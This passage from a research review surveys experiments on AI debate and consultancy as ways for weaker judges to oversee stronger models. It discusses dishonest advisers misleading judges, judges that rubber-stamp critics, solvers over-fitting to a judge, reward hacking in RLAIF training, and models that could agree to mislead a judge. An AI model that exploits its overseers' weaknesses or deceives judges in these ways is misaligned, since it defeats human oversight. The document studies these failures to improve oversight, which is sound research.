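In consultancy, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so an adviser who always persuades the judge leaves accuracy at 50%. If the adviser persuades the judge 80% of the time, accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if the judge accepts every piece of correct advice. This setup therefore causes some of the decline in accuracy under consultancy.

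But best-of-N also helped advisers more when they were defending a wrong answer than when they were defending a correct one. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so choosing the best of several arguments mostly strengthened the case for wrong ones.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) objects to comparing the two formats by accuracy at all. It proposes measuring how much more a judge believes an agent that tells the truth than one that lies:

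$$\log p_{\text{truth}}-\log p_{\text{lie}}$$

In debate, the two probabilities add up to one, so this measure contains the same information as accuracy. In consultancy they don't, so judges with the same accuracy can have very different scores. The objection is sound but probably doesn't overturn Khan and colleagues' result. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with its consultant 72% of the time before they trained it as a judge. A judge with that agreement rate and 54% accuracy would accept 76% of correct advice and 68% of wrong advice, for a score of 0.11. Debate at 76% accuracy scores 1.15.

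A greater weakness is that the debaters differed in more than persuasiveness. The best predictor of a debater's rating was the underlying model, so the curve is largely a comparison of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Higher-rated debaters also used longer quotations, more verified quotations and fewer invented ones, so their ratings may partly reflect skill at finding and copying passages.

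The evidence from human judges is more limited. They were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected. But they were about equally accurate with each of the weaker debaters, even though the two were 139 points apart in the model judges' ratings.

### Finding passages or refuting arguments

Verified quotations work like the pixels in the 2018 game, since debaters can choose what to reveal but can't fake it. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on this verification. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and a judge who couldn't read the story would have no way to tell.

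Debate may have helped mainly by finding the right passages. Elasky and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this, noting that the advantage weakens when judges can see the text. Khan and colleagues' own tests also support this explanation. They compared debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done slightly better with quotations alone.

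Replies didn't help model judges much either. Debaters can't rebut each other until the second round, because neither has seen the other's argument in the first. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues used three rounds anyway, to give the debaters time to attack and defend. Arnesen and colleagues similarly found that two cases written separately were almost as useful to their judge as a debate.

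Human judges, too, relied heavily on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations, although none usually decided after the first round. Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a person chose the wrong answer and found that some errors had several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
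| Correct side didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread or missed evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a wrong adviser | – | 74% |

Most of these failures happened because the judge never saw the right passage. In debate, the story often contained a quotation that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest debater didn't use it. A dishonest consultant could leave such a passage out, and the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

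Even if debate helps mainly by finding passages, having an opponent is still useful. Consultants, who argue without an opponent, had the same quotation tool and the same total word limit, but the model judge scored only 54% with them.

Debaters can also refute an argument with a quotation, as in the human debate about "The Cool War". A debate limited to quotations therefore still allows some refutation, though without explanation. To separate the effect of refutation from that of the quoted evidence, researchers could compare passages that debaters choose independently with passages they choose in reply to each other.

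No judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment had both the story and a debate. GPT-4-Turbo was 17 points more accurate when it read the story without a debate than when it judged a debate without the story, so debate was a poor substitute for access to the text. The researchers also tried debate on ten other benchmarks, with nothing hidden and GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate did worse than answering directly on all but one, a test of common misconceptions. Claude 2 also did no better on general-knowledge questions after reading debates by the stronger GPT-4. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

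### What later experiments repeated

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the hidden-text debates on QuALITY and two other sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. As before, debate beat both consultancy and the judge alone but did not beat a judge who could read the text.

The effect of persuasiveness was less clear. Best-of-N and the number of turns made little difference to accuracy. Stronger debaters did make judges more accurate, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random instead of using the most tempting one, so a skilled debater may have had less to add. The earlier Anthropic experiment had found no strong link between debater strength and judge accuracy.

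*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which modelled its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, varied the strength of both judges and debaters. Strength affected results similarly on QuALITY and logic puzzles, but hardly at all on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles. Kenton and colleagues had noted that BoolQ's questions may be answerable without the article, which would leave debaters little useful evidence to find.

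In a small course project, Anthony Fleming repeated Khan and colleagues' experiment without making the debaters more persuasive and found that debate could still help. Outside fiction, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Their final verdicts correlated more strongly with the truth after debate (0.41) than after consultancy (0.20).

Kenton and colleagues thought an information gap was too narrow a stand-in for superhuman ability, and Carro and colleagues repeated this criticism in October 2026.

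## Debates in which the judge sees all the evidence

When the judge has already read all the evidence, a debater can't win by finding the right passage. Debate has to help the judge reason, which is closer to the purpose Irving and colleagues had in mind. Khan and colleagues had little success with such debates, but in most of them the same model argued and judged, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

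### Weak judges and strong debaters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges that were weaker than the debaters. They turned nine sets of questions into choices between a right and a wrong answer, and drew 128 questions from each. Three sets came with a text that the judge couldn't see. In another five, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered college-level knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, mathematics and artificial logic problems. The last set used images, which the judge could also see.

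Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds before four different judges. On the five datasets where the judge saw all the evidence, debate did better than consultancy in which the adviser had to defend an assigned answer, but it seldom did better than the judge answering alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
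| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They concluded that debate had a small benefit or none. A single result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference there (p = 0.11).

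Stronger debaters didn't clearly help either. When the judge could see all the evidence, strong and weak models were similarly persuasive, perhaps because the judge depended less on the debaters. Asking the judge to reason before deciding left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges who worked through a problem themselves then ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

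These models were instructed to debate but not trained to do it. Their training in honesty may also have made them poor liars, as it may have with Khan and colleagues' debaters. Google DeepMind tried training models to debate in a later study.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Because assigned consultancy is an easy baseline, Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, an idea from a 2024 post by Fabien Roger. They reused the consultancies they had already run, keeping those in which the assigned answer was the one the model gave when asked directly. They made a matching selection of debates, in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other had to oppose it.

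Debate's advantage in accuracy disappeared once the model could choose which answer to argue for. The model chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images, so a judge could do well by agreeing with it. On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the best judge was about equally accurate with both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate.

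But in debate, judges were much better at rejecting the model's mistakes and somewhat worse at accepting its correct answers. This matters if developers use the verdicts as rewards. A judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 84% of the time is also right 84% of the time, but the adviser learns nothing because every answer earns the same reward.

In a hypothetical example, the adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts 80 of the right answers and 14 of the 16 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 82%. In debate, the judge accepts 71 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 79%. Debate is less accurate overall, but it rewards six fewer wrong answers.

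When the adviser was wrong, judges were also less accurate in open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, than in assigned consultancy, where it is given one. This is probably because questions that mislead a strong model are harder than average. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random may therefore make supervision look easier than it is.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues went further and let both sides choose their position. They called the format proposer-critic debate:

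1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution, then says whether it agrees and why.
3. Both write two further rounds of speeches, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round.
4. The judge, who has seen the problem from the start, decides whether the solution is right.

The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check every verdict.

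They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the wrong ones it accepts, *c* the right ones it rejects and *d* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}+\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. If 61 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 61%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38 because the judge catches none of the 39 mistakes.

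Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and 14.0 with Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The differences in the other two pairings were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was significant.

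In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), the researchers added three pairings on mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
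| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

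Debate also beat consultancy in two of the mathematics pairings, but there consultancy did worse than showing the judge the solution alone, because the proposer's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Open consultancy can therefore be an easy baseline too. Compared with the solution alone, debate gained about five points for the larger Qwen pair and nothing for gpt-oss. The three gains on code and grid puzzles are more convincing, since debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

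In the three successful pairings on code and grid puzzles, rebuttals added almost nothing, and judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate, so the gain from debate did not come just from giving the judge more to read. The critique mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. In the three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often.

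Julian Michael, who had worked on the human debates of 2023, raised two objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are right, a random judge who accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so the measure could favour debate.

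The researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by about 11 points in both grid-puzzle pairings, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two mathematics pairings. These gains are smaller than those in macro-F1 but still significant.

Michael's other objection was that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer, and nothing rewards it for misleading the judge. The researchers agreed that the format is not adversarial. Their results therefore show that a second opinion from a capable critic can help a weaker judge, but they don't test whether an honest debater wins when its opponent is trying to deceive the judge.

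### When a second opinion helps

Elasky and colleagues explained the difference between the pairings by two conditions, both of which have to hold:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better, so neither could add much to its judge's own assessment. Yet every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them.

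The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and counted how often it did any reasoning of its own. In the successful pairings, it did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these judges tended to report that the two sides disagreed without checking which was right.

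The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge poorly predicted whether debate would help the judge. Debate helped only the larger Qwen judge, whose debater solved 8.5 percentage points more programming problems than it did. The gap was about the same for gpt-oss (8.7 points) and wider for the smaller Qwen models (13.2 points).

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairings are too few to establish the rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. It also can't separate their effects from that of general ability, since the judges that checked claims were mostly the more capable models.

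Later figures suggest that even the successful judges may not have been checking for themselves. In the successful pairings on code and grid puzzles, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", although they were told to check.

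If so, debate worked because the critic was usually right and honest. A developer could get nearly the same verdicts by asking the critic directly. The judge adds protection only if it can tell when the critic is wrong. In the three pairings with reported figures, the judge's recall in those cases was only 0.47 to 0.56. Every judge also came from the same family of models as its critic, so the two may miss the same things.

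### People with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges, whereas those experiments had no human judges. They ran five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in most of the experiments. The researchers hid nothing from the judges, but the judges were not experts in the subject and the debaters knew more.

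The researchers chose judges so that about half had a mistaken general belief, then asked them about something more specific. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each judge chose between two such statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

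Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. When the researchers asked about a related topic after the debate instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance.

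Confident judges were right somewhat more often. Among judges who had read a debate in either the individual or the group experiment, 61% were right overall, as were 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 94% of the time at similar confidence, but they could rely on verified quotations from a story.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also tested people with strong prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The GPT-4o debaters had source articles that the judges lacked, so debate may have helped partly by giving the judges evidence from those articles.

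Final accuracy among judges with mainstream views was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptics it was 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not significant. Most of the harm from consultancy came from judges abandoning correct answers, which happened in 22.9% of consultancies with mainstream judges, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Here too, assigning the adviser an answer weakened the consultancy baseline. The reported results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser defended the correct answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If the adviser had chosen its own answer and been right on about 70% of claims, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1%. GPT-4o might well have been that accurate, since it could read the articles, though judges would probably have found its own mistakes harder to catch than assigned ones.

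### What juries added

Carro and colleagues also tested several kinds of jury, which Voudouris had proposed as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors. They calculated what groups of people would have decided by majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the vote. Individual judges in the same experiments were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting added only one to four points. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the question for three to ten minutes. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When people discussed the question with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

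For juries of language models, the researchers used prompts to give some jurors a correct general belief and others a false one. They set up panels of three or seven with a one-juror majority that was either right or wrong. In three-member panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

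Even without that requirement, jurors tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In those three-member panels, outnumbered jurors gave up correct answers 25.8% of the time and wrong ones 17.7%. In panels that mixed several models, outnumbered jurors gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones (18.7% versus 25.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of one model became slightly less accurate. The mixed jurors also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds explain the difference.

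Larger panels were not significantly better. These results fit Voudouris's warning that adding jurors with the same bias doesn't remove it, though the researchers had assigned the jurors their beliefs. In a real debate, the shared errors would come from the models' training, and the developer might not know what they were.

### How large the gap can be

Debate might work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since debate lowered accuracy for both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their model judges, but call it tentative because they didn't systematically vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

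*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. It gives each system an Elo rating for general ability and a separate rating for skill at a particular oversight game. Skill is flat while a system is too weak for the game, rises with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered the game. The study uses these curves to model a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which oversees one stronger still.

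At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player in an ordinary contest would win about ten games in eleven, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for a task about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates were lower for stronger systems.

Debate scores highest, but the games differ in much more than the method of oversight. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% may be weak evidence about the value of the arguments. That rate would also be far too low to rely on.

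### Resolving disagreements together

A weak judge may do better if the stronger models settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. They used only questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right.

In the debates, each model defended its original answer to the end. In the alternative method, both models tried to find the truth. At each turn they looked for the crux, the point their disagreement depended on, and could then keep their answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a much weaker judge read the exchange and chose an answer. The averages below cover two pairs of strong models, two judges and three sets of questions.

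| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate of the two strong models, answering alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Debate was also worse on average than giving the judge two separate explanations. Earlier experiments had found that debaters' replies add little, but here arguing seems to have made the judge's task harder.

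However, the judge had almost no influence on the accuracy of the collaborative method, which depended almost entirely on the two strong models. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as the judge, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge then had little chance of noticing. On average, the method did slightly worse than the more accurate of the two models working alone, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which model that was.

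Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and say that debate is just as vulnerable if they aren't. But debate rewards one model for exposing the other, while the collaborative method would let two models that wanted to mislead the judge agree on a false answer. The experiment is good evidence that honest models benefit from working through their differences, but weak evidence that a judge could supervise models this way. The advantage of collaboration also depended on the judge. For one pair of strong models, it helped the weakest judge by 6.3 points but was about three points worse than debate for the stronger judges.

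### Why people and models may judge differently

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. Without an implanted belief, accuracy rose significantly for GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though not significantly, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

One reason is that the larger models already knew most of the answers. Their accuracy started at 85% to 93%, compared with 41% for people, so they had far fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers for it to undermine. Even Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate after the debates than the human judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model judge couldn't have known a fictional plot in advance, and it improved greatly.

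The implanted beliefs may also differ from real ones. Carro and colleagues told models to answer from a certain point of view, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may be following the first part of the instruction rather than failing to understand the argument. Models also differ in how they treat this kind of instruction. When told to hold false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

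Kenton and colleagues suggest another cause. Developers train models mainly to answer questions and choose training methods by how well the models answer them, whereas judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. If this is the problem, training judges on debates should help. This explanation would also fit the transcripts in which weaker judges summarised a critic's objection without testing it.

Models sometimes judge debates as well as people do, or better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were 70.1% accurate after debates about COVID-19, and GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate. Models told to imitate the human participants, including their beliefs about the disease, reached 78.5% when the debaters knew whom the models were imitating.

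The ordinary GPT-4o judge and the human judges gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so they shared some mistakes but far from all. A model judge with the same average accuracy as people can therefore reward arguments that people would reject, and experiments that use only model judges would not reveal this.

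## Training debaters compared with prompting and sampling

A judge's errors do the most damage when a debater trains on the judge's verdicts, because training reinforces any argument that exploits those errors. Most of the language models in earlier experiments relied on prompts, sometimes combined with best-of-N sampling, and were never trained on verdicts.

### What each method optimises

Prompting leaves the model's weights fixed. Developers instead optimise the instructions by trying several wordings and keeping the one that works best, as Khan and colleagues did to raise their debaters' win rate.

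Best-of-N also leaves the weights alone, but the judge, or a model standing in for it, selects the output. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, describes how strong this selection is when a model has already written a fixed pool of *P* answers. Rank the answers by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to *P* for the highest. If *n* random draws from the pool compete (the same answer can come up twice), the answer with rank *r* wins with probability

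$$\left(\frac{r}{P}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{P}\right)^n$$

If a model is equally likely to write any of 50 responses, best-of-N sampling selects the judge's favourite 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. But it can only select from responses the model already writes.

In self-play training, the judge's verdicts change the model's weights over many rounds and thousands of questions. Small changes add up, so a model can end up arguing in a way it would almost never have tried at the start. It can also discover a trick on one question and use it on all the others.

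The 2018 proposal is to train models through debate. Training succeeds if the debaters' opening answers become more accurate, because only those answers matter once it ends. Most experiments measure the judge's accuracy instead, and when the experimenters assign the answers, the debaters have none of their own to improve.

### Preference training on QuALITY

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge that could not see the story. They first trained the judge on verdicts that people had given in two earlier experiments, then kept it fixed while the debaters trained. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the judge and debaters had trained together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the improvement.

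The debater began by imitating speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then trained through self-play:

1. Two copies debate a question, each defending an assigned answer. At each of its two turns, one copy writes two alternative speeches, so the debate branches into four versions.
2. The judge reads each version and gives its confidence in that copy's answer.
3. Each speech scores the average confidence over the versions that contain it.
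4. The model compares the alternatives in pairs, three per debate, and learns to make the better speech more likely.

The usual form of this method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches score *c*₁ and *c*₂, the model trains to prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(c_1-c_2)}}$$

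The target is for a speech that leaves the judge 70% confident to beat one that leaves the judge 50% confident about 80% of the time. If the judge's confidence is 51% for one speech and 50% for the other, the target is only 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those trained only by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' reward never depended on the correct answers.

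Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before training and about 50% of the time after, but became no more accurate. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech repeated their first.

The debaters' improvement also carried over to a different judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade the trained judge in particular.

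The four-point gain may come mostly from the extra quotations. The judge was just as accurate with debaters trained for a single turn, who had no chance to reply, as with those trained for two. The comparison with consultancy is also limited, because the trained consultants persuaded the judge only half the time. More training might have made them misleading enough to lower accuracy, as the more persuasive consultants did in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

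The experiment's later training also did not reward the debater for choosing the correct side, which is the part of debate that matters after training. When the researchers let the imitation-trained debater choose a side, it chose the correct one 66% of the time.

### Best-of-N as a rehearsal for training

Arcadia Alignment studied debates in which a solver writes its own answer and a critic attacks it. Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so the group used best-of-N to imitate their effect. The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

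For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some debates it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 calls and the cost to about $500 a question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination. Arcadia Alignment could then vary the pressure on each side separately by changing how many draws the solver or the critic could choose from. With unlimited draws, the solver would look for the solution that survives its worst critique:

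$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c)$$

where *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after reading critique *c*.

Suppose the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.7 when it reads them without a critique. The solver picks the wrong one. If the best critique lowers the wrong solution's score to 0.3 and the right one's only to 0.6, the solver gets a higher score with the right one.

On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The solver was over-fitting to the judge, a form of judge hacking. Adding a critic stopped this on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. On the grid puzzles, the judge's score was already a good guide to correctness, and selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points.

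Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. On the first two, the solver did worse when it used a similar amount of text to think alone, so more text doesn't explain the gains. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than the debate.

Choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed the solver's accuracy. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped a lot, while looking for the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If this holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from examining a solution several times rather than from an opponent trying harder to win.

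The average conceals differences between questions. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly when the critic could calculate a counterexample. One problem concerned a random walk on a tree with *N* branches of length *M*, and asked how many steps it takes on average to visit every point. The solver had guessed a formula from a single example:

$$NM(NM+N-1)$$

In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no error, which left the solver with a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger one, the critic tried two branches of length 1, for which the formula gives 6, and said the correct answer was 4. The solver's chance fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the critic was right to reject the formula but made a mistake of its own, which the judge evidently didn't catch.

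Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat the result for stronger critics as conclusive. The sample was small, the estimates became noisier as the critic chose from more draws, and the solver may not have been under enough optimization pressure for a stronger critic to matter. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so a critic often raised and withdrew several objections before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

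Best-of-N also can't show whether a trick learned on one question works on others. The group considers success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for training to succeed.

### Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested prompted debaters in 2024 and have since trained debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward instead of a person. The researchers used competition mathematics so they could check every answer, but withheld the correct answers from both kinds of training.

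The trained model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

1. The model, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The ordinary method skips this step.
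3. The judge decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the answer, and the critic's is the share that reject it. If six of the eight votes accept, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver on the correct answers. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked as follows:

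| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers gained 4.7 points over the ordinary method, and debate gained 2.1 of them. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is uncertain because only one run used the correct answers, whereas the debate figure pools four runs with different settings and the ordinary figure pools three. Debate would have recovered about 37% of the gap if that one run had peaked one point higher, and about 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

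After accuracy peaked with the ordinary method, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training and could easily miss the ordinary method's peak, so comparing the peaks understates the practical advantage of debate.

Part of that stability could come from slower training, because Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. But debate also reached a higher peak, which slower learning alone wouldn't explain. In matches between earlier and later versions, the solver showed no clear improvement after about 40% of training, and the critic showed none after about 25%. The researchers saw no sign of the circular training that Irving and colleagues had feared.

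### How the judge's quality changed

The researchers measured judge hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right and *b* wrong answers, and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

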